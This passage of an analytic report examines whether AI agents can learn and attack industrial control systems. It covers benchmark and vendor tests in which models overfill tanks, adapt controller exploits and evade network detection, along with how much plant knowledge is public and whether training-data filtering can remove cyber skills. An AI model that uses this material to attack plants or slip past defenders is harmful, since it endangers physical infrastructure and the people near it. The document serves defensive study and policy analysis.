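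Still, as in the example of the thirty yes-or-no facts, a fairly short look at the target could be enough. GPT 5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions. An agent also needs to learn only the part of the plant it is targeting. To overfill one tank, it needs just the few values that affect that tank, and it can find them by changing a value and watching the level.

Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs, giving the agent more information about the state of the process but still hiding the controller's program and the meaning of its values. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 38 to 57, and the success rate among runs in which the agent had changed a relevant value rose from 44% to 64%. The researchers suggest that operators keep detailed measurements separate from permission to change settings. Many plants already keep such measurements in a data historian that can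 be reached from the office network.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs full knowledge of a particular industrial system beforehand, because a capable agent can learn it by interacting with the system. They support this well for simple processes on a single controller. The reassuring conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the model has no other way to get target knowledge, which is false for an agent that can interact with such a system.

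The benchmark made the attacker's work easier in other ways. The researchers told the agents how to experiment, by changing one value or a small group of values at a time and then checking the response. They also chose the harmful state, so no agent had to work out what would damage the plant. After every run, they restored the controller and the simulated process. In a real plant, a failed experiment might trip the safety system or bring an engineer to the control room, and nobody would reset the plant for another attempt.

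### Planning and adapting an attack

Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to construct complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

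Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether these gaps reflect skill, refusals or the way the company ran the test. Its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the scores. A plan may also contain mistakes that show up only when someone carries it out. Even so, the top scores suggest that the best models can assemble a plan without much difficulty once they have the facts about a target.

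Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could study them. They estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks, though an unknown share of the time saved came from having built some of the attack tools in advance. When one of these tools failed, Claude used a different known technique to get past the same Windows protection. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already outdated when Anthropic published the account.

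Forescout's test went much less smoothly. The company had a working attack on one industrial controller and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities are among the users of such controllers. Claude had the first attack, the second controller's software and a physical unit for testing. It had to discover product knowledge, meaning facts that are true of every unit of that model running that software.

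Claude got the attack working, but a researcher had to steer it out of dead ends, correct false leads and point to the part of the software that contained the flaw. The last stage of the work cost $535.74 in model usage fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But once the attack worked, Claude produced two different payloads for it within 12 minutes.

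The company then asked Claude to extend the attack to allow remote control of the device. One of the test programs overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller. In a laboratory, this mistake costs only the price of a controller, but an attacker who made it in a plant would lose the device and probably reveal the intrusion.

### Looking around without being noticed

An attacker who observes a fact on the target's network often leaves a trace there, unlike one who deduces it. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls, the division of the network into zones and the security software on individual machines slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote start of a motor. The models often found another way, but no one was trying to remove them from the network.

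An attacker's odds depend heavily on whether defenders notice its failed attempts. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, as in "Cooling Tower", and that the attempts are independent. If it makes ten attempts and nobody notices, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the agent out, its chance stays at 30%. Interrupting attempts in progress would lower it further.

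AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes ranges in which AI defenders change the network while an AI attacker works. In an ordinary range, only the attacker changes anything, so what it learned in the first hour is still true in the tenth. In a defended network, someone may change a password or disconnect a machine in that time, and the attacker then has to look again and risk discovery again.

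Defenders can also falsify what an attacker observes. ExecutiveBiz describes a Booz Allen product that plants misleading cues across a network to steer an attacker's AI away from valuable systems and towards decoys, and records how the AI reacts. Stuxnet used similar deception against defenders when it replayed old readings to the operators at Natanz. An agent that learns everything on the spot may be easier to fool than an attacker with stolen drawings, who can check what the network shows against them.

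But reconnaissance can be very hard to detect. *PCaaD* found that some ways of querying a controller would stand out on an industrial network, while others look like the routine requests that operators' screens send all day. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already map networks without necessarily setting off alerts. Greig reports that in the campaign American agencies warned of in August 2026, the attackers disguised their AI-written scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Spreading queries over weeks also helps, and an agent can do that easily.

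### What the network does not contain

Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers knew things about the Natanz plant that they could not have learned from its computers. If he is right, an agent that can read a plant's whole network will still miss some knowledge, possibly including the reasons behind the design and how the equipment behaves in conditions that never arise in normal operation.

General engineering knowledge can fill some of this gap. Help Net Security, drawing on a Kaspersky survey of about forty attacks in the second quarter of 2026, describes an intrusion at an Israeli food producer. The attacker changed valve settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Any refrigeration engineer could explain that compressors cannot survive liquid, but the attacker also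 had to know which valves to open in this plant.

Help Net Security argues that such understanding of the machinery is scarce, and that it separates attacks that do real damage from the attempts that Kaspersky's researchers call "timid, lazy, or clumsy". But much of this understanding is general engineering knowledge rather than knowledge of a specific target. It is in textbooks and manuals, and a language model has probably been trained on many of them. If attackers have mainly lacked this general knowledge, a model could help them considerably, even if its training data included nothing about the plant.

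The article's contrasting example supports its argument less well than it suggests. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of an error in the code that checked whether it had reached a target. The function for changing chlorine levels and pressure was also largely unwritten. Its developers may well have known little about water treatment, but the faults that the security company Darktrace found were bad and unfinished programming, which current models could probably have helped with.

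A plant's behaviour in abnormal conditions is harder to learn. Operators try hard to keep it out of dangerous states, so its data historian contains few examples of them. The files at Natanz, for example, may not have shown what happens in a centrifuge whose valves stay shut. An agent on the network can see how a tank responds to a pump during normal operation, but it would have to break a rotor to see how one fails.

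This matters more at some plants than at others. An attacker can predict from a textbook that liquid will wreck a compressor, but probably not how the weakest part of an unusual chemical reactor will fail. *PLCBench* is near the easy end of this range. Its tanks and heaters are standard examples in control engineering, and a simplified simulation determined how they responded. *CritBench* (2026) tests models on 81 tasks involving electrical substation equipment. Most of its tasks about finding and collecting information are in the easier levels, and the harder levels are mostly about manipulating the physical process or avoiding detection.

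### Which parts of the barrier have fallen

Time and expertise are now much less of an obstacle. In Monterrey, an attacker with no evident knowledge of industrial systems had a likely route to one within hours. According to Pogorelec, single runs in Booz Allen's laboratory combined work that used to take several specialists several days. The exact savings are uncertain because these comparisons rely on estimates of what people would have needed, not on measurements of people doing the same task. Forescout's experience shows that the saving can be zero when the work involves the inner workings of an unfamiliar device. But newer models have come out since most of these tests, and AISI's results suggest that such limits may not last long.

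Gaining access to a target has been a stronger barrier than learning how it works. AISI, Zhou and colleagues, and Forescout all gave their models a connection to the target, so most of the evidence of AI agents learning a plant on the spot comes from agents that were given access. Booz Allen's models broke through the outer defences of a laboratory, but default passwords still worked there. In Monterrey default passwords didn't work, and a reasonably good password was enough to stop the attack. Access is still not a dependable barrier, since the attackers in Poland found default passwords at one energy site after another.

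On physical understanding, *PLCBench* shows that a good model can steer a simple process into a dangerous state if someone tells it which state to aim for. No test in the table required a model to study a complicated real plant, decide for itself what would cause lasting damage, and do it while the staff responded. It is unknown whether a model could do this, because nobody has published a trial, and one would be hard to run safely.

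Testing may be the most durable obstacle for attackers who want controlled destruction. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges before they used it. An agent that has copied a plant's files could perhaps write a simulation and practise on that, but the simulation would be least reliable in the abnormal states that matter most, because the files contain little about them. An attacker who could buy the same equipment would be much better off, as Langner expected for standardised plants. An attacker who only wants to stop the machinery, as at the smaller Polish plant, has little need to test.

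## How much target-specific knowledge is public

On 8 April 2008 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, toured the enrichment plant at Natanz with photographers, and his website later published the pictures. One shows him looking at the control-room screens. Three years later, Langner showed that anyone who knew what to look for could read the structure of a cascade off those screens. Iran had published some target-specific knowledge about its own secret plant, which counts against the premise that such knowledge is largely absent from the text on which developers train models.

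Each green dot on the screen is a working centrifuge, and the dots form four rows because the machines stand in four lines. Below them is a row of grey bars, one for each stage. Counting from the right, the legible bars are one, two, three, four, five, six and five dots wide. Multiplying by the four rows gives 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 20 centrifuges, the same numbers that appear in Stuxnet's code. The website's address, printed across the picture, hides the next bar. Schneier on Security's *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle* and iTnews' *Stuxnet a 'perfect match' to Iran nuclear facility, photo reveals* both noted that the photographs were still online.

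An attacker with this picture would have known the exact stage sizes rather than the scientists' approximation, but not which end of the cascade was stage 1. Later footage probably showed that too. In a video from February 2010, Langner could make out the number of the pressure sensor at the feed stage, along with pipes, valves and live readings. He had assumed such details were top secret, but Iran seemed eager to broadcast them.

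He never found a Siemens controller in any of the footage. The most revealing photograph of Natanz showed the stage sizes, but the speed attack, which was probably the more effective weapon, depended on the Siemens equipment and hardly on the stage sizes. Stuxnet's designers can't have learned the stage sizes from that photograph, because someone had already submitted the first known version of the malware to an antivirus service in 2007.

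The picture was also much easier to interpret in hindsight, because Langner already had Stuxnet's list of numbers and was looking for a match. A photograph adds nothing to a collection of text until somebody describes it, as he did in 2011. A model trained today may well be able to give the stage sizes, because so many people have written about them, but Iran has since changed its cascades.

### Counting what governments publish

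The closest thing to a general count is *Mapping the Risks* (2004), by the American research organisation RAND. It covers geospatial information, meaning maps, charts, aerial images and other data tied to a place. US agencies had taken some of this information offline after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and two government mapping agencies asked RAND how much of a risk it posed.

RAND's analysts planned imaginary attacks on a range of targets to work out what an attacker would need to know. They also searched more than 5,000 federal websites, found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial information, and picked out the 629 datasets that looked most sensitive. Initially, 493 of these seemed to contain relevant information. When the analysts compared them with what attackers would need, only 36 still looked useful, and none was essential to an attack. Four of the 36 were hard to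 replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected all four.

The finding that under 1% of the datasets were both useful and unique understates how much useful information was public. The word "unique" is important in the title of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004). Of the 36 useful datasets, 32 were not unique because an attacker could get much the same information elsewhere. The analysts found over 300 alternative sources, including a scuba diver's web page on conditions around offshore oil platforms and a cyclist's photographs of the inside of a major dam. Because only 4 datasets were both useful and unique, the government could achieve little by withdrawing its data. The 36 useful datasets are a better guide to how much was public, though even they are a small share of a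 sample chosen for looking sensitive.

In their summary of the study, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) say that attackers have plenty of information for choosing a target but little for planning the attack. They can easily find out where a power station is, but not its internal layout, weak points or current security practices. This fits the third premise well, since the facts needed to plan an attack are mostly target-specific.

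But RAND focused on bombs and armed assaults, and only 5 of the 629 datasets dealt with communications. It also counted visiting the site as an alternative source, which is little help to a remote hacker. It didn't consider what an attacker might learn by combining sources. RAND did make an exception for data that reveals hidden choke points in a power grid or telecommunications network, and a graduate student had recently shown how much of that data anyone could piece together.

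### Sean Gorman's map

Blumenfeld (2003) reported in *The Washington Post* that Gorman, a student at George Mason University in Virginia, had used only public material from the internet to map American business and industry together with the fibre-optic cables that connect them. Gorman could pick a bank in Manhattan and see whose cables ran into it, and he used mathematical formulas to find the links whose loss would do the most harm. When he and his research partner, Laurie Schintler, showed the map to the technology chiefs of large financial companies, the chiefs suggested not letting them leave the building with the laptop. Richard Clarke, who had until recently been the White House's head of cyberterrorism, said Gorman should hand in his dissertation, get his grade and burn it.

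Gorman calculated where the choke points were from many sources that were probably harmless on their own, so an official who checked them one at a time might have found nothing to withhold. Some facts about a target can be derived from other facts about it, even when nobody could derive them from general knowledge. A capable model with a search tool could presumably do some of this work too.

It's hard to say how good the map was, because the university let Gorman publish only the most general parts of his work and the newspaper agreed not to print his results. Outsiders had to rely on the alarm of people who had seen it. A map of cables is also more useful for a physical attack than for a cyberattack, since it doesn't contain router passwords or controller settings.

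### Tenders, job adverts and exposed devices

Companies also routinely disclose facts about their systems. A waterworks that invites bids for new equipment often has to describe what it already runs so that bidders can offer something compatible. Suppliers publish case studies that name the customer and the product. On networking sites, staff list the systems they look after. A job advert that requires experience with a particular control system strongly suggests that the plant uses it. These details can be combined. For example, Langner identified the pressure controllers at Natanz by matching television footage to a picture in an online sales advert.

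Search engines that continuously scan the internet also provide details of individual connected devices, typically the address, product and software version, but seldom what the device controls. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* reports a search of one such engine for five product lines of industrial controller. The search found more than 13,000 devices, nearly all with at least one publicly known flaw. A device's owner has no chance to notice an attacker looking it up this way, because the attacker never connects to the device.

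From most of these sources, an attacker can learn which products an organisation owns and then read the manuals. The sources rarely include the wiring, the alarm limits or the passwords. Leaks are the main exception, as with the Polish manufacturer whose stolen firewall configuration appeared on a criminal forum. So the premise holds fairly well for the facts needed for controlled destruction, but less well for the facts that help an attacker get in.

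### What a model would remember

Even if a tender document describing a plant's control system ends up in the training data, a model trained on it only once will probably be unable to repeat its contents. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers added invented facts to a model's training text. Each exposure to a fact changed the weights a little, and the effect faded unless the fact appeared again.

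*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) varied how often small models saw each invented fact. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 1 to 10. The paper cites an earlier experiment on artificial text in which models reached near-perfect memorisation after about 1,000 exposures.

Language models learn a fact better from varied accounts than from copies of the same sentence. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model twenty invented facts in sequence and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 2.9% of the questions correctly when each fact had been one repeated statement, and 36.8% when the training examples had varied. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a similar limit to repetition in models that learn to match search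 queries to web addresses. After seeing each pair 16 times, a small model ranked the right address first for 67.4% of the pairs, beating a model more than twenty times its size that had seen each pair twice. But the extra repetition reduced the small model's accuracy on new queries for the same pages from 17.9% to 14.5%. A tender notice copied word for word on a dozen websites is therefore a poor way to teach a model about a waterworks.

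Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall in 38 finished models, including some of the largest. They asked each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula fitted the scores moderately well:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters (weights) in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The largest model tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Most plants' wiring probably appears in far fewer than 32 public documents.

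In the formula, making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600. Larger models may therefore retain many facts that today's models lose, which is a risk for anyone relying on that loss. The comparison is rough because extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, and because nobody controlled what the models were trained on.

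In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of them. Models stored obscure facts almost as often as famous ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 percentage points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. A model's failure to answer a question about a plant is therefore weak evidence that it never learned the answer. However, even an obscure Wikipedia fact is probably repeated far more often than a line in a tender document.

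A model that lacks a fact may also generate a false answer. One small model that Smith and colleagues tested produced references by an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often cited a real paper but got a detail wrong. An attacker who needs the exact address of a valve would be worse off with a plausible but wrong address than with no answer, and might not discover the mistake until the attack failed.

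Plants also change after a model's training ends. Developers can train a model further on newer documents, but *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models trained this way barely learned updated facts about rarely mentioned subjects, or soon lost them.

Search avoids nearly all of these problems. A fact may need to appear hundreds of times in training data before a model memorises it, but a search engine can find it on a single page published that morning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. It also notes that knowledge of a field helps a model write good queries. Smith and colleagues recommend looking up the rarest facts instead of relying on a model's memory.

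The third premise is therefore mostly right about what a model holds in its weights, because target facts are scarce in public text and models retain rare facts badly. It is much less reassuring about an agent that can search the web or read files inside a network it has entered.

### Keeping the facts from attackers

If the danger lies in what an agent can look up, a plant's owner might do more good by controlling the documents. In the United States, a 2002 law lets companies tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure without exposing them to freedom-of-information requests. This makes companies more willing to report, but it keeps the details from independent researchers and nearby residents. The law doesn't cover what a company puts on its own website, and other laws require companies to disclose certain information, such as the toxic chemicals a factory releases.

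Withdrawing documents that are already public has a poor record. RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had taken offline after the 2001 attacks, and rated 35 of them as having little or no significance for an attacker. Its analysts could assess many of them only because archive sites had kept copies. Training sets and private collections also contain old copies, so withdrawal works best for facts that will soon be out of date, such as the layout of a network about to be rebuilt.

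Restricting public information about targets hurts people who use it for ordinary reasons. Baker and colleagues mention fishing crews and oil companies that need accurate nautical charts, and emergency services that need current maps. One member of a mailing list for network operators wrote that a map like Gorman's would be very useful for finding companies to carry his traffic (quoted in Mauch, 2003, *Re: Backbone Infrastructure and Secrecy*). RAND recommends that officials ask whether information would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, and what everyone else would lose if it were restricted. The last question is the hardest because no one has a good way to measure the benefits of open data.

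Secrecy can also keep defenders from learning about their own weaknesses. The financial executives who saw Gorman's map were surprised at how much their systems depended on one another, and decided to hold an exercise simulating a combined cyberattack and bombing. Reason's *Fiber Con* (2003) argued for building spare cables instead of hiding the existing ones, since anyone who digs beside a railway line will sooner or later hit an important one. Spare cables would be the better protection, but building them takes years. Michael Vatis, who had headed the government's infrastructure protection centre, told Blumenfeld that he didn't believe in security through obscurity, but acknowledged that the time between exposing a weakness and fixing it is dangerous.

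The compromise over Gorman's work seems sensible. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman offered to publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. He later co-founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients. The people who could fix the weaknesses got to see them, though smaller companies and outside researchers presumably did not. Withholding passwords and controller settings is easier to justify, because hardly anyone outside the plant has a legitimate use for them.

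Owners can also leave true facts in place and add false ones. The Booz Allen product that steers intruding agents towards decoys works this way. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says that coordinated countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in the company's own tests. If an agent would otherwise succeed 30% of the time, a 95% cut would reduce that to 1.5%. That would protect one plant very well, but an attacker who tried 100 such plants would still have a 78% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. Attackers will also learn to recognise decoys, and a vendor's test can't measure how quickly.

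Decoys also make work for defenders, who have to maintain them and keep them believable, and staff may waste time on a machine that doesn't exist. Some of the 13,000 exposed controllers that researchers counted could have been decoys, which makes it harder to tell how many real plants need help.

An owner could also publish false documents. These would probably not change what a model remembers, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact by further training typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. But a single false page could mislead an agent that searches the web. It could also mislead a firefighter or a repair contractor, so false information belongs inside the network, where the owner can tell staff which machines are fake.

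## What filtering could remove, layer by layer

A developer can control what a model learns during training, but not what an agent finds on the web or inside a plant's network. Experiments in biology and medicine show that filtering training data can sharply reduce what a model learns. Only one published experiment seems to have included cybersecurity, and it tested how well models predicted research papers, not how well they carried out attacks. The case for or against filtering cybersecurity data therefore rests largely on results from other fields.

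### Results from biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep models ignorant of weapons-related biology even if someone later tried to teach it to them. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Another language model drew up the filter's list of suspect terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strongest filter used only the keyword search and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version added the classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the keyword search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

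The researchers tested the models on WMDP, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about half the biology questions right. The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models learned some of it but still knew much less than the unfiltered model, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Supplying the missing facts in the context worked much better. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against attacks that supplied the facts this way. None of the defences withstood an attacker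 who both retrained the model and supplied the facts in the context.

Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

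The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The team compared six kinds of classifier, and a large model with written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when the team used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

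In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge from language models while trying to preserve the rest of biology. They flagged individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the models learned nothing from predicting the flagged ones. They could therefore filter out one sentence without discarding the useful page around it. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold cut. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

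Pathogens and diseases probably suit filtering better than hacking does, because they have distinctive names and most uses of a language model don't depend on them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic or a habit such as rudeness. They say the question is still open for closely intertwined abilities, such as offensive hacking and defensive security. They also cite an ineffective attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. That failure is hard to learn from because, as O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025, companies that reported filtering did not say how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made.

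### An experiment that included cybersecurity

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text, code and research papers, and treated four subjects as removable: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The cybersecurity text consisted of about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, or 0.25% of the training data.

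They measured the effect of filtering by how far back it set a model's training. Let L be a model's error in predicting text on some subject, and let s(L) be the number of training steps that an unfiltered model needs to bring its error down to L. The compute ratio is then

R = s(L of the filtered model) / s(L of the unfiltered model)

A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference. A ratio of 0.5 means the filtered model predicts the subject only as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through its training.

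The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the ratio fell for the removed subjects and stayed high for the others. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn features of language that they could learn from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject and can therefore be filtered out.

Imperfect labels weakened the filter considerably. In one test, half of the training text had no subject label, so the filter let it through, and the ratio for the removed subjects averaged 0.85. Roland and colleagues designed an alternative called GRAM, which gives the model a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Text labelled as cybersecurity always updates the cybersecurity module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can later remove the module and most of the knowledge with it. In the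 same test, GRAM lowered the ratio to 0.60, perhaps because even unlabelled text on a subject mostly updated the module that already specialised in it.

This is weak evidence about hacking. The main results are averages over several subjects, and the models were still trained on 2.4 billion tokens of mainstream code and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text, apparently including any security material in them. The example sentence for the cybersecurity results is about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying things, which has little to do with breaking into a network. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its production models, and isn't sure it ever will.

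### When removing documents makes a difference

The measure of uncertainty from the heating example and the thirty valves and pumps also gives a limit on what a filter can achieve. Let T be the fact that an attacker needs, G the general knowledge that the model keeps, and D the documents that the filter removes. The most that the filter can add to the model's uncertainty about T is

I(T; D | G) = H(T|G) − H(T|G, D)

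This is the uncertainty about T without the documents minus the uncertainty with them. It is zero if the documents contain no information about T. It is also zero if G already determines T, because the model can then work out T without the documents. So filtering can withhold only facts that are in the training text and that the model couldn't derive from everything else.

Viral genomes meet both conditions. Nobody can deduce a virus's full genetic sequence from general biology, and public databases contain many such sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But further training on the missing genomes can restore some of the model's abilities. A fact that a model reads later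 effectively joins G, so having filtered it out earlier no longer helps.

Like H(T|G), the formula doesn't account for effort. A filter scores zero if it only makes a model work out an attack for itself, but that might be enough to stop a weak model completely and slow down a strong one. This matters most for general technique, which may be hard to derive even if it is possible in principle.

### Does attack skill come with coding skill?

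Anthropic's statements about where attack skill comes from largely support the fourth premise, that general technique is derivable or too entangled to remove. The company did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's skill at attacks came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic says the cyber skill of Sonnet 5, a weaker model, also "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

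Some outsiders doubt the account of Mythos. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the improvement came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This is a guess about a company's private methods, but if it is right, Mythos is poor evidence that attack skill develops without deliberate training.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more useful case because Anthropic deliberately held back cyber-focused training. Anthropic rates it as comparable to the more restricted Mythos 5 at AI research and development. In tests built on OSS-Fuzz, a project that checks open-source software for flaws, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026).

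Finding flaws therefore seems to come with general ability, while exploiting them seems to depend more on something that Opus 5 lacked. To find a flaw, a model has to read code and notice where the code will do something its programmer didn't intend, which is also how a programmer finds an ordinary bug. To exploit the flaw, the model has to get past protections that compilers and operating systems add, which takes more specialised techniques. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate, though the two models probably differ in other ways too.

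Opus 5 lost some skill without any reported filtering of its pretraining data. Anthropic withheld practice at cyber tasks, but the pretraining data presumably still included a great deal about security. If practice matters more than pretraining text, a developer who wants a model that is worse at attacks may achieve more by changing the later training than by removing documents.

Anthropic had tried to reduce its models' cyber skills before. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" (quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). The statement does not show whether it filtered text, changed the later training or did something else. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the writer thezvi describes the new model as better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity. The effort may have cancelled the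 gains in cybersecurity that a better model would otherwise have had, but it did not make the model clearly worse at it than Opus 4.6.

None of this shows what a model would do if it had not been trained on text about attacks. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the security text and one without, and have both try to break into a practice network. Nobody appears to have published such a test. A model the size of O'Brien's would be fairly cheap to train, but it would probably be too weak to carry out an intrusion even if its training data were unfiltered. Only a few companies can afford to train two versions of a model that is capable enough.

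A strong model would probably still rediscover many attack techniques. The people who first thought of them had mostly learned how computers work from ordinary sources, and a model good enough at programming to replace a skilled engineer has learned the same things. It might take longer than a model that had read the literature, and it would miss tricks that depend on odd facts about particular systems.

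### Separating attack from defence

The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes removing much of the information that defenders use. Its list includes attackers' methods, catalogues of known flaws, the protections that make flaws harder to exploit, the capabilities of antivirus programs, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to see whether it breaks. A model trained without this information might still write decent code, but it would be little help to an administrator deciding which updates to install first.

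The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the broader point that the ability to find a vulnerability helps both attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to patch it. The Forum's members are AI companies with a commercial reason to keep their models good at finding vulnerabilities, but the point seems right. It applies most strongly to the general techniques that are also the easiest to derive.

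Even the cyber part of WMDP, the standard test of hazardous cyber knowledge, includes harmless questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who read 128 of its questions judged 20 of them not dangerous at all. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. A filter that made a model fail this question would also make it worse at using a computer.

One result suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are easier to separate than this implies. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity when it handles a forbidden subject, without changing its weights. Accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by less than a percentage point. This gives some support to the idea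 that a filter could be precise, but MMLU is mostly not about programming, so the result doesn't show whether the model became worse at writing or repairing code. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also run it without the redirection.

A cyber filter would also have to catch nearly all offensive security text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could give them a dangerous ability. In a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens, if 0.25% were offensive security text and a filter caught 95% of it, 1.25 billion tokens would get through. That is about four times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their models. Text scattered through a long training run probably teaches less than the same text concentrated at the end, but the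 leak would still be large.

A model can learn some skills from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Attack technique is probably scattered in a similar way, through bug reports, code comments and the notes that accompany software updates. Rathi and Radford also found that a mediocre classifier can work well if the developer sets it to discard anything doubtful and has enough computing power to make up for the useful text lost. The doubtful text is mostly biology in medicine, but in security it would include much of the writing that teaches people to program carefully.

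### The best case: manuals and protocols

Product knowledge looks like a much better candidate for filtering. The relevant documents are specialised, and few people outside the industry need them. A keyword search like O'Brien's would suit them because they use distinctive names for devices, protocols and functions. A model could not derive the contents once they were removed, because they are largely arbitrary. Models also remember rare facts poorly, so they would retain only part of this material even without a filter.

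There is also evidence that losing this knowledge would hinder attackers. In the PLCBench tests, agents failed most often because they could not communicate with the controller, and nearly all of these failures involved the two controllers whose protocols they struggled with. If a filter made every industrial protocol as unfamiliar as those two, it might stop more attempts than keeping all the plant's details secret did.

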